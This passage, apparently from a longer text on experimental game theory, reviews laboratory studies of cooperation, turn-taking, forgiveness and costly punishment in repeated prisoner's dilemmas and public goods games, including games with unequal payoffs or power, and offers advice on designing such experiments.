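An experimenter can also encourage offers by lowering the stakes at the beginning. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that the same two people played twice. The stakes for the two rounds totaled ten units. In a round with a stake of x, two cooperators got 3x each, two defectors got x each, and a lone defector got 4x while the cooperator got nothing.

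In five sessions a computer divided the stakes between the two rounds at random, and in three others the players proposed the division themselves. Each session had 22 people, who played at least 20 of these two-round games with changing partners. Joint earnings were highest when about two thirds of the stakes were in the second round, whoever had chosen the division. Players gradually discovered this. In the two 20-game sessions where they made the proposals, the share of players who put more than half of the stakes into the second round, on average, rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six.

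Starting small works because players risk little by trying to cooperate in the first round, and if both do, each has more reason to trust the other when the stakes rise. But if the first-round stakes are too small, even a selfish player gives up little by cooperating, so cooperation is no longer a good sign that a player can be trusted. The large second round is also a stronger temptation to defect.

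In the route game, the experimenter could pay a tenth of the normal rate for the first 50 rounds. An unreturned offer would then cost a player only as much as 10 points do at the normal rate. But a pair in the route game, unlike players in the two-round prisoner's dilemma, also has to discover a pattern, and low stakes may not help with that. In the original experiment, an offer cost only one cent, yet some players still hardly ever changed roads. The experimenter should include a comparison group that earns the full rate from the start, and check whether lower pay raises switching rates. If it doubles both players' switching rates, the expected wait for an episode falls to a quarter of what it was.

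## Punishment: withdrawing cooperation and paying to harm

Once two players have started taking turns on the freeway, each can gain by keeping it when it is the other's turn. The other player can respond by refusing to give it up as well. This is punishment by withdrawal, and it uses only the ordinary choices of the game. Some experiments also let players pay from their own earnings to reduce someone else's, which is costly punishment. Researchers often call both "punishment", but results about one do not carry over to the other, and they require different experimental designs.

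### Withdrawing from turn-taking

Suppose Ann and Ben have been swapping roads after every round, but Ann stays on the freeway when it is her turn to take the side road. Ben is on the freeway too, so both get 0 points, instead of Ann losing 100 and Ben gaining 300. If Ben takes the side road in the next round as planned, Ann gains 300 and he loses 100. If this pattern continues, Ann averages 150 points per round and Ben averages −50.

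Ben can stop it by staying on the freeway too. In a round when Ann would have been alone there, she then gets 300 points less, and Ben gets 100 more than he would on the side road. He loses points only later, because both players get 0 per round instead of an average of 100 until one of them makes a new offer.

Helbing and colleagues describe a cycle of cooperation, selfish move, punishment, new offer and return to cooperation. They note that it pays less on average than unbroken turn-taking. How the players share the loss depends on who makes the new offer. In this table each stage lasts two rounds:

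| Stage | Ann makes the new offer: Ann, Ben | Ben makes the new offer: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 200, 200 | 200, 200 |
| Ann keeps the freeway | 300, −100 | 300, −100 |
| Ben stays there too | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One of them makes an offer | −100, 300 | 300, −100 |
| **Average per round** | **50, 50** | **100, 0** |

If Ben makes the offer, Ann averages 100 points, the same as she would have earned by taking turns honestly. The punishment hasn't hurt her, so Ben has a good reason to wait for Ann. But if Ann is waiting for Ben, they will share the freeway for the rest of the match.

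They can avoid this if both follow the rule that a player who misses a turn on the side road still owes it, and the other stays on the freeway until that turn is taken. If Ann makes up for the missed turn immediately, the pattern is delayed by one round, and each player loses about 100 points in a long match. Under this rule, a player does worse by missing a turn when the continuation probability is above 1/3. The threshold is the same if both players instead return to the freeway for good after a missed turn. So turn-taking doesn't need harsh punishment, provided both players agree on whose turn it is.

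Not everyone punishes, however. Helbing and colleagues show one pair in which player 1 stopped alternating for a while to make extra profits. Player 2 did not respond and kept alternating. Both still earned a high average, but their earnings grew at different rates, and the researchers call the outcome unfair. Player 2 would have earned more by staying on the freeway, even in the short run. Perhaps player 2 expected player 1 to resume alternating, or didn't want to put the arrangement at risk. The tiny stakes may also have mattered, since ten rounds of this treatment cost a player only 15 cents compared with turn-taking.

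Helbing and colleagues argue that repeated punishment can reinforce turn-taking. This is plausible, but the players' choices can't confirm it, because someone who stays on the freeway to punish makes the same choice as someone who is selfish or isn't paying attention. An experimenter could study withdrawal directly by pairing people with a program and telling them so. The program would take turns for 20 rounds and then keep the freeway. For half of the participants, it would make up for its missed turn as soon as they withdrew, and for the rest it would wait for them to make a new offer. The experimenter could then see how soon people withdraw and how many give in first, although people may be more patient with a program than with a person who has cheated them.

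### What a mistake costs

Most research on withdrawing cooperation uses prisoner's dilemmas in which the pair does best if both cooperate in every round. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) reviews the strategies that theorists have studied most. Grim responds to a defection by defecting in every later round, and in the version used here a player's own defection triggers this too. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous choice. Tit-for-two-tats is more forgiving and defects only after the other player defects twice in a row.

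All three sustain full cooperation if nobody ever slips. But people press the wrong key or misremember what happened, and then the strategies have very different costs. Suppose that joint cooperation pays 6 points each and joint defection 0, and that a lone defector gets 8 while the cooperator loses 2. With a continuation probability of 7/8, players can expect seven more rounds after the current one. If two players use the same strategy and one of them defects by mistake, these are their expected losses in later rounds, assuming no further mistakes:

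| Both players use | Loss to the player who punishes | Loss to the player who slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 42 | 42 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19 | 23 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | 0 |

Under grim, the slip ends cooperation for good. Under tit-for-tat, the punisher defects in the next round while the other player cooperates, and they keep taking turns defecting until someone makes another mistake. Each averages 3 points per round instead of 6.

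Tit-for-two-tats avoids all of this, but a selfish player can exploit it by defecting every other round. This never triggers the punishment, and the selfish player averages 7 points while the forgiving player averages 2. So a player deciding how much to forgive needs to know how often defections are accidents.

In the route game, tit-for-tat works even worse. Two players who copy each other's last choice take turns perfectly if they start on different roads. But if one stays on the freeway by mistake, both get stuck there. If one takes the side road by mistake, both get stuck on the side road, losing 200 points each in every round. A good rule for turn-taking has to keep count of the turns. Rossetti and Hilbe list one such strategy, cumulative reciprocity. A player counts the rounds in which only the other player defected, subtracts the rounds in which only they themselves defected, and defects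 only when the tally exceeds a limit, such as three. In the route game, the tally would be turns given minus turns received.

### An experiment with deliberate noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people punish when they can't be sure that a defection was intended. At Harvard, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8 and a new partner for each match. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but they saw their partner's resulting move without knowing whether it had been reversed. At this rate, the computer reverses at least one of the two choices in 23 per cent of rounds, and an eight-round match has a 12 per cent chance of having no errors.

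A player who cooperated always gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the treatment. When the partner gained 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32 per cent of their choices in the last four matches. When the partner gained 4, 5 or 8, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and players cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 per cent of those choices respectively.

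With the benefit at 8 points, the researchers also ran sessions with fewer errors or none. The first two columns of percentages below show how often people cooperated overall and how often they went on cooperating straight after a partner's first defection. The last shows how often people who had begun to punish returned to cooperating in the next round:

| Chance of a reversed choice | Cooperated overall | Ignored the first defection | Stopped punishing |
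|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were more forgiving when a defection might have been an accident, and many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was accidental. The researchers were surprised that forgiveness was somewhat higher at the lower error rate than at the higher one.

To see whether forgiving paid, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how common each strategy was among the players and simulated how each would do against that mixture. These are the expected points per match for four of them, with errors at 1/8:

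| Benefit to the partner | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 points | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 5 points | 12.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| 8 points | 24.0 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 21.0 |

Forgiving players lost out to the many who defected when cooperation was worth little, but when it was worth a lot, tit-for-two-tats earned 24 per cent more than grim. This advantage depends on the other players' strategies, and would disappear if most of them had learned to defect in alternate rounds. A player who defected first and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have done slightly better still, but hardly anyone seems to have tried it.

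People in this experiment probably forgave for strategic reasons more than out of kindness. At the end of each session, they decided how much money to give to a stranger, and those who gave more were not more likely to overlook a defection. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2016 replication by Camerer and colleagues as successful, meaning that they found a significant effect in the same direction.

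### "Winners don't punish"

Three years before the last of those sessions, the same researchers and Martin Nowak had tested what happens when players can pay to harm each other. Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 3/4. In two of the four sessions they could only cooperate or defect. In the other two they could also choose to punish, which took the place of cooperating or defecting in that round. One unit was worth ten cents:

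| Choice | Effect on the player | Effect on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +2 or +3 |
| Defect | +1 | −1 |
| Punish | −1 | −4 |

When cooperating gave the partner 2 units, players cooperated in 21 per cent of their choices without the punishment option and in 52 per cent with it. When it gave 3 units, the figures were 43 and 60 per cent. But average earnings did not change significantly in either case.

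The gains from extra cooperation and the losses from punishment almost cancelled out. With the lower benefit, each act of cooperation adds 1 unit to the pair's total, a defection adds nothing, and a punishment destroys 5. Cooperation rose by 31 percentage points, which added about 0.31 units per choice. Players punished in 7.6 per cent of choices, which destroyed about 0.38 units per choice. With the higher benefit, the gain was about 0.33 and the loss 0.29.

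Punishment also tended to provoke retaliation. In one match, a player responded to a defection by punishing three times, the partner punished four times, and they finished with −20 and −14 units. In another, a player responded to defection by defecting rather than punishing, and the two later returned to cooperating.

The title "Winners don't punish" comes from a comparison between individuals. People who punished more often earned less, and the five highest earners in one session never punished. How often people cooperated or defected had no clear relationship with their earnings. Dreber and colleagues concluded that costly punishment is "maladaptive" in games of cooperation.

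### Why the correlation proves less than it seems to

The experimenters did not assign who would punish. Someone who happens to meet several defectors will earn less than average, even without ever punishing, and will also have more occasions to punish. This alone could produce a negative correlation between punishment and earnings.

Dreber and colleagues anticipated the objection that people who punished more earned less because they happened to meet more defectors. They looked at how likely each person was to punish immediately after a partner's defection, which doesn't automatically rise with the number of defectors that person meets. People who were more likely to punish in that situation still earned less. This makes bad luck a weaker explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Four defections in a row are more provoking than one defection followed by cooperation, so people who met stubborn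 defectors may have punished a larger share of defections. People who punish readily may also play differently in other ways.

<br>

Part of the correlation also comes from the direct cost of punishing. In the session with the lower benefit, each additional punishment was associated with average earnings 0.042 units lower per round, or about 3.3 units over the average of 79 rounds played. In the other session, the total was about 2.3 units. Choosing to punish instead of defecting has an immediate cost of 2 units, which could account for most of the difference. Punishing evidently didn't bring enough later cooperation to cover that cost, but the figures are weak evidence that it made partners behave worse.

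The comparison between sessions with and without the option avoids these problems, since players didn't choose which kind of session they were in. But players changed partners at random within a session, so the 1,230 matches aren't independent, and each session counts as a single observation. There was only one session for each set of conditions.

### Punishment in groups

In a group, withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone, including those who have been cooperating, whereas costly punishment can target one person. Most research on costly punishment uses public goods games, where people pay into a common pot.

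Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Contributing a token therefore earned the group 1.6 but cost the contributor 0.6. Everyone played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, some in one order and some in the other. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce a member's income from that round. Selfish players who knew that there were only ten rounds should never have paid for this, so the option should have changed nothing. These are the average contributions in tokens:

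| | All rounds, without punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, without | Last round, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

All ten of the fixed groups contributed more when punishment was possible. People who contributed less than the others received more punishment, and in the fixed groups 89 per cent of those punished for contributing less than they could contributed more in the next round. The evidence from the changing groups is weaker than it looks because they came from only three sessions, although the effect was large in each.

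Punishment lowered earnings at first. In the fixed groups, earnings were higher with punishment than without it from round 4 onwards, and about 20 per cent higher by the last round. In the changing groups, they were higher only in the last two rounds.

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003), by the same two researchers, adds that people punish even when they can't gain from it, and attributes this to anger and other negative emotions towards those who don't contribute. Sigmund (2007) writes that contributions in that experiment rose to almost 100 per cent, even when players knew they would never meet the same person again.

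The 2000 experiment favoured punishment by making it hard to retaliate against the right person. Players didn't learn who had punished them, and the computer shuffled the order in which it displayed the other members' contributions, so players couldn't follow one person from round to round. Some players punished contributors anyway, and Fehr and Gächter suggest "blind revenge" as one of several possible reasons. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, later studied 16 groups of participants from different places and found that punishment of people who cooperate is widespread, which an experiment with students from a single university couldn't have shown.

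### Ten rounds or fifty

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that earlier experiments had found punishment unprofitable only because they were too short. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that they had 207 people play a public goods game in fixed groups of three, for either ten or fifty rounds. Players knew the number of rounds in advance. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every member, and a player could spend one token to deduct three from another member.

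In the ten-round games, people contributed about 3.6 more tokens with punishment but earned 4.7 fewer per round. In the fifty-round games, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a statement from the University of Nottingham, explains that in long games the possibility of punishment was usually enough, so players rarely had to use it.

The fall in the cost of punishment from the short games to the long ones did more to make punishment profitable than the rise in contributions did. Each contributed token adds half a token to the group's total, so the extra contributions were worth about 1.8 tokens per player per round in the short games and 4.8 in the long ones. Given the payoffs, punishment must have cost about 6.5 tokens per player per round in the short games and about 1.8 in the long ones.

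In the first ten rounds, players in the long games already contributed more and punished less than those in the short games. So an experimenter can't use a short game to predict the results of a fifty-round one, or vice versa. Average earnings also fell sharply in round 50, when people could punish without fear of the consequences.

This finding doesn't contradict that of Dreber and colleagues. Their matches lasted just over three rounds on average, and they acknowledged that punishment might be beneficial in longer experiments. The games also differed in the number of players, the price of punishing and whether punishing replaced another choice, so we can't tell from these experiments which differences matter.

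### One experiment with 360 conditions

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played up to 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could reward each other, and the cost and force of punishment varied too. The researchers tested 360 conditions on 7,100 people recruited online. Half of the conditions allowed punishment, and each was paired with an otherwise identical condition that did not.

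They first ran 320 conditions, mostly with a single group each, to look for patterns. They then chose 40 new conditions at random and ran each with 8 to 12 groups to check whether the patterns held. To compare games with different payoffs, they used a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, with no punishments or rewards in either case.

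| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first stage | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second stage | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings on the 0–1 scale, first stage | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings on the 0–1 scale, second stage | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions but, on average, lowered earnings, although the second fall was not quite statistically significant. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings. In the second stage, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

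Those extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because they are the highest and lowest of 20 imprecise estimates. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that real differences between settings account for 37 per cent of the variation in these estimates, and chance for the rest. Their tests indicate that chance alone is unlikely to explain all the variation.

A statistical model trained on the first stage explained 53 per cent of the variation in earnings with punishment in the new settings. The average forecast from 53 social scientists explained 2 per cent, and the average from 500 members of the public explained 5 per cent. None of the 553 people beat the model. The gap between the model and the experts is uncertain because there were only 20 settings to predict, but the experts clearly couldn't predict where punishment would help.

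Whether players could communicate mattered most. When the researchers scrambled that information, the model's error rose by 60 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent when they scrambled the number of rounds. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate. This complicates the lesson from the fifty-round games, though the longest games here had only 30 rounds. The ratio of harm to cost made almost no difference to the predictions, which may mean that it matters little or that the model failed to learn its effect.

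In the second stage, each of the 20 comparisons had 8 to 12 groups per condition, which made it about as large as Fehr and Gächter's experiment with ten fixed groups. One team ran them all with the same software and procedures, yet the estimated effects of punishment on earnings ranged from a 44 per cent loss to a 29 per cent gain. Two laboratories could therefore each run one of these experiments competently and reach opposite conclusions. A small study can be used to estimate, with a wide margin of error, whether punishment raised earnings under its own conditions, but not whether it does so in general. Small studies are more reliable for contributions, which punishment raised on average in both stages.

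### Adding a punishment option to a small experiment

The experiment first needs a control group whose members cannot pay to harm their partners. The experimenter should randomly assign pairs to the two conditions within each session and keep everything else the same, including the time between rounds. Reports should give the amount of cooperation, the cost of punishing and the final earnings separately, because pairs can cooperate more and still earn less.

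The ratio of cost to harm should be fixed and easy to understand. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's income for the round, and the price per point increased with the number of points, so the ratio varied. The experimenter should also compare punishing with simply withdrawing cooperation. Dreber and colleagues described their punishment option as costing 1 unit and removing 4. But a player who punished instead of defecting gave up 2 units to cost the partner an extra 3, or 1.5 units of harm for each unit given up.

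In the route game, a player who misses a turn on the side road gains 100 points at once, so a deduction of 120 would more than cancel the gain. At a ratio of one to three, the punisher would give up 40 points to impose it. But by staying on the freeway, the punisher can already make the other player lose 300 points without losing any points at the time. The main advantage of a paid deduction may be that nobody can mistake it for ordinary selfishness. A third group, whose members can send a free complaint that deducts nothing, would show how much of any effect comes from the message alone.

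Experimenters need to decide deliberately how to handle retaliation, because in a pair the punished player always knows who punished them. One way to limit retaliation is to offer the deduction only to a player whose partner has just been alone on the freeway and then stayed there. The punished player then can't deduct in return unless the punisher also keeps the freeway out of turn. To measure the effect of retaliation, an experimenter can follow Engelmann and Nikiforakis, who compared 30-round games with no punishment, standard punishment and a richer set of punishment strategies. These rules assume that both players can punish equally hard.

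The match has to be long enough for later gains to make up for any early losses. Ten rounds are too few, and 300 are probably plenty. Players shouldn't know which round is the last. The results should show earnings in the first and last 50 rounds separately.

To test whether punishing raises players' earnings, an experimenter can have the computer withhold the option to punish after a random half of the missed turns. Players then face the same provocation with and without the option. If they earn more over the next 20 rounds when they had it, the difference can't be due to bad luck in meeting a selfish partner.

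## Players with unequal payoffs or unequal power

When players have unequal positions, one can end up well ahead even if both make the same effort. They may then both want to cooperate but disagree about what each owes the other, as Alchian and Williams did.

### One game with several fair outcomes

Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, used a game with these payoffs. The advantaged player's number comes first:

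| | Disadvantaged player cooperates | Disadvantaged player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantaged player cooperates** | 12, 8 | 0, 12 |
| **Advantaged player defects** | 18, 0 | 6, 4 |

Defecting always gains the advantaged player 6 points and the disadvantaged player 4, so it is dominant for both. Let a be the share of rounds in which the advantaged player cooperates, and d the share for the disadvantaged player. Their average earnings per round are then:

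- advantaged player: 6 − 6a + 12d
- disadvantaged player: 4 + 8a − 4d

If both players cooperate equally often, the advantaged player earns one and a half times as much as the disadvantaged player, whatever the rate. For them to earn the same, the disadvantaged player's cooperation rate, d, has to be (7a − 1)/8, where a is the advantaged player's rate. If the advantaged player always cooperates, d is 3/4, so the disadvantaged player has to defect in every fourth round. Over four rounds, the advantaged player then gets 12 three times and 0 once, the disadvantaged player gets 8 three times and 12 once, and both average 9.

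A pair could also try to give both players the same gain over constant defection, which lies between these two solutions:

| What the pair equalises | How often the disadvantaged player defects | Advantaged player earns | Disadvantaged player earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Never | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Gains over constant defection | 1 round in 8 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 19 |
| Earnings | 1 round in 4 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

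Rewarding players in proportion to their contributions is ambiguous, because they can measure a contribution by what the contributor gives up or by what the partner receives. The advantaged player gives up 6 points to cooperate and the other gives up 4. Under full cooperation they gain 6 and 4 points, exactly in proportion to what they give up. But the advantaged player's cooperation is worth 8 points to the partner, while the disadvantaged player's is worth 12, so by the second measure the disadvantaged player contributes more and receives less.

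Two people who both play tit-for-tat cooperate about equally often but don't earn equal amounts in these unequal games, even if neither meant to favour equal moves over equal earnings. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) makes the same distinction for a general class of unequal games, and uses "fair" only for payoffs on the line between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

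Equal earnings are also harder to sustain. If both players respond to any departure from the agreed pattern by defecting for good, full cooperation is an equilibrium when the continuation probability is at least 1/2, while the four-round pattern requires about 0.77. In the round before the partner's turn to defect, the advantaged player expects to earn nothing in the next round, and so is tempted to defect first and take 18 points.

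### What happened when people played it

Beckenkamp and colleagues had 54 students at the University of Bonn play 40 rounds with the same partner, and the students knew when the game would end. Nine pairs played the unequal game. In another nine pairs, both players had the advantaged player's payoffs, and in the last nine, both had the disadvantaged player's.

| | Both have the higher payoffs | Both have the lower payoffs | Unequal payoffs |
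|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to cooperate | 59% | 70% | 39% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Pairs that cooperated jointly for more than 20 rounds in a row | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The second row is evidence against the idea that pairs cooperated little simply to even out their earnings, because mutual defection helps neither player. The advantaged players cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds and the disadvantaged players in 37 per cent. To equalise earnings at that level of cooperation, the disadvantaged players would have had to cooperate in only 23 per cent. The advantaged players averaged about 8 points per round and the disadvantaged players about 5.8, so even the advantaged players earned less than the 9 points they would have got by letting their partners defect every fourth round.

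No pair found that pattern. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds, which gave them averages of 9 and 6. Beckenkamp and colleagues review an experiment, published by Lave in 1965, in which one pair solved a similar problem. Joint cooperation gave one player 2 points and the other 5. The pair cooperated for five rounds and let the disadvantaged player defect in the sixth. Other early studies suggest that people rarely discover such patterns unless they can communicate, but that the patterns are stable once established.

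With nine pairs per treatment, the evidence that inequality reduced cooperation is modest. The comparison with the 18 equal pairs only just reached significance in a one-sided test. The two equal games differed only in the scale of their payoffs, yet their cooperation rates differed by 11 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. But earlier experiments support the finding. When Sheposh and Gallo tripled one player's payoffs in 1973, cooperation was 31 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the equal game. In a 1974 experiment by Talley, knowing each other's payoffs increased cooperation between equals and reduced it between unequals. This suggests that people were reacting to how their payoffs compared with the other player's, since tripling someone's payoffs doesn't change which choice pays more.

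Cooperation also depends on the order of moves. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games*, also found less cooperation with unequal payoffs when both players chose at once. When players moved in turn, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player went first. Perhaps a disadvantaged player who moves second is tempted to defect to even out earnings, while an advantaged player who moves second has no such reason. The 2006 working paper of the same title also reports that the option not to play raised cooperation among those who chose to play, both when payoffs were equal and when the disadvantaged player moved first.

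### When the players' ideas of fairness diverge

Inequality doesn't always reduce cooperation. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) tested more than 1,600 people in 16 treatments. In the two-player versions, each pair received 48 tokens per round, split either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12. In some treatments, each token one player contributed also added more to the common pot than a token from the other player.

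In half of the two-player treatments, the players shared the pot equally, so two players who contributed everything earned the same, whatever they started with. Players contributed about 70 per cent of their tokens both when they were equal and when the more productive player had more tokens. When the less productive player had more, contributions fell to about 55 per cent. Full contribution by both players is not an equilibrium in that case, because the richer player can't gain enough from it.

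In the other half, each player got a reward of 20, but only if their contributions reached a threshold. With tokens split 36 and 12 and equal productivity, they needed to put in 24 between them. They could divide the burden in several ways:

| What the pair equalises | Richer player gives | Poorer player gives | Richer player ends with | Poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount given | 12 | 12 | 44 | 20 |
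| Share of tokens given | 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
| Earnings | 24 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The last arrangement is not an equilibrium in a single round, because the richer player would earn more by keeping all 36 tokens. The first two are equilibria, but the richer player prefers the first and the poorer player prefers the second. Pairs with unequal tokens reached the threshold less often than equal pairs, especially in the early rounds, and earned less in total.

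This fits the idea that disagreement about fairness lowers contributions, but doesn't prove it, because unequal tokens alone also lowered contributions in the first kind of game. In that game, both standards of fairness, giving the same share of tokens and earning the same amount, favoured giving everything.

People may also give up money to avoid inequality within a round. In *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), Lv, Wang and colleagues had pairs play a coordination game for 20 rounds. The players could take turns getting the higher of two unequal payoffs, which averaged 150 points each per round, or they could each take 100 points every round. Taking turns was the most common solution, but more pairs chose the equal payoffs when the unequal ones were 250 and 50 than when they were 180 and 120. Pairs that chose the equal payoffs earned a third less than they would have by taking turns, which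 would also have given both players the same total after every two rounds.

Punishment can increase the money players lose when they disagree about fairness. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2011), in *Normative Conflict & Feuds*, compared public goods games with one plausible rule for contributing to games with several. Punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation when there were several, because players could feel they had been punished for following a reasonable rule. The threat of a feud kept contributions up, but the money lost to feuding cancelled out the whole gain.

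Unequal groups can also enforce an unequal rule. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl first surveyed people who were not playing and found that they held firm but conflicting views about fair contributions. In the experiment, contributions fell towards zero in all groups without punishment, but large and stable differences in contributions emerged when punishment was possible. In *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017) tested communication and rewards instead. These brought equal groups to full efficiency but not unequal ones, where people had to choose between the largest total payoff and the most equal division.

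### Strong and weak punishers

Players can also have the same payoffs but unequal power. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, expected punishment to work better when the target could not retaliate as strongly. At University College London, 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds, knowing only that a match would last between 20 and 100. After each round, a player could pay one unit to punish their partner, who lost one unit if the punisher was "weak" and four if the punisher was "strong". The experimenters assigned strength at random, and everyone played one match against each type.

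| Share of rounds in which the player cooperated | Weak partner | Strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 70% | 77% |
| Strong player | 78% | 84% |

Both types cooperated more with a strong partner. But actual punishment didn't seem to help. Players who had just defected cooperated in the next round 48 per cent of the time if their partner had cooperated, and 10 per cent of the time if the partner had defected too. The next table covers only the cases in which the partner had cooperated, and shows how often the defector then switched to cooperation:

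| Who had defected | Not punished | Punished |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 43% | 35% |
| Strong player with a weak partner | 59% | 61% |
| Strong player with a strong partner | 71% | 22% |

Players never retaliated after a weak partner punished them, but they retaliated in more than a fifth of their opportunities after a strong partner did. Players could also sit out a round, and weak players facing strong ones did this 19 per cent of the time.

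Bone and colleagues conclude that a partner's cooperation was enough to get defectors to cooperate again and that punishment added nothing. The claim about punishment is plausible, but players chose when to punish, as in the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, and they may have punished the more stubborn defectors. They also chose when to cooperate, and a partner who cooperates after a defection is more likely to be in a pair that was already getting on well. Only the partner's strength was assigned at random. People cooperated six or seven percentage points more when their partner could hurt them badly, so the threat of punishment may have worked even though carrying it out did not.

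In a follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), the same researchers let another 120 people choose how long to cooperate in each round, from zero to five seconds, because players with only two choices can't respond to punishment by cooperating a little more. A strong player could now give up one unit to remove six from their partner. Punishment still had no detectable effect on the target's next choice, and people again tended to cooperate more with strong partners.

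One reason may be that cheating still put a player ahead of the partner, even after punishment. In the first experiment, someone who defected against a cooperator gained 3 units while the cooperator lost 2. A strong punishment changed their totals to −1 and −3. The defector had lost money by cheating but was still two units ahead, so punishment would not deter someone who mainly wanted to beat the partner.

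### The power to replace a partner

The threat of exclusion had a larger effect on how players divided their earnings. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one "double player" play separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players" for 60 rounds. In 17 groups, the partners were fixed. Another 29 groups had a third single player who waited without earning anything, and after every ten rounds the double player could replace one active partner with the waiting player.

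| | Fixed partners | Replaceable partners |
|---|---|---|
| Double player cooperated | 39% | 45% |
| Single players cooperated | 42% | 55% |
| Double player's earnings per interaction | 20.7 cents | 24.3 cents |
| Single players' earnings per interaction | 18.8 cents | 19.4 cents |

Each interaction produced 4.2 cents more with replacement, and the double player received 3.6 cents of that. The figures for single players cover only the rounds they played. Three people shared two places, so a single player was active for 40 of the 60 rounds on average and earned about €7.80 in total, compared with €11.30 in the groups without replacement.

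Game theory allows for this but doesn't require it. With fixed partners, any player can secure 10 cents per round by defecting. A player whom the double player can exclude has no such guarantee, so more unequal divisions become equilibria, although equal ones remain possible. Hilbe and colleagues classified 13 of the 29 double players with the power of replacement as extortioners, meaning they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. Only one of the 17 double players without that power met this definition. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while in the other 16 groups with replacement both sides earned 22.1. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since someone who cooperates less than a cooperative partner necessarily earns more.

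The groups with replacement also had an extra member, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the double player's power. In a third treatment, the computer could exchange partners at random. Single players would face the same risk of exclusion, but nobody could use it to demand cooperation.

### Designing an experiment with unequal positions

The experimenter should assign positions at random and tell the players so. Otherwise, a difference between positions may reflect differences between the people in them. But random assignment can also affect what players consider fair. Beckenkamp and colleagues suggest that disadvantaged players may feel entitled to an occasional defection when the advantage is arbitrary. To test this, an experimenter could assign the better position by lottery in half of the pairs and by quiz score in the other half, then compare how well the two groups cooperate.

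Swapping positions between matches helps to separate the effect of a player's character from that of their position, as it would have with Alchian and Williams. Half of the players should start in each position. In a 1967 experiment by McKeown and colleagues, everyone played the weaker position first, so the effect of position can't be separated from that of experience. Like any change of partners, swapping also makes the results of different matches depend on one another. Wang and colleagues had everyone play once in each position with a new partner, but still counted every pair in each session as independent. A cautious analysis would use only the first match.

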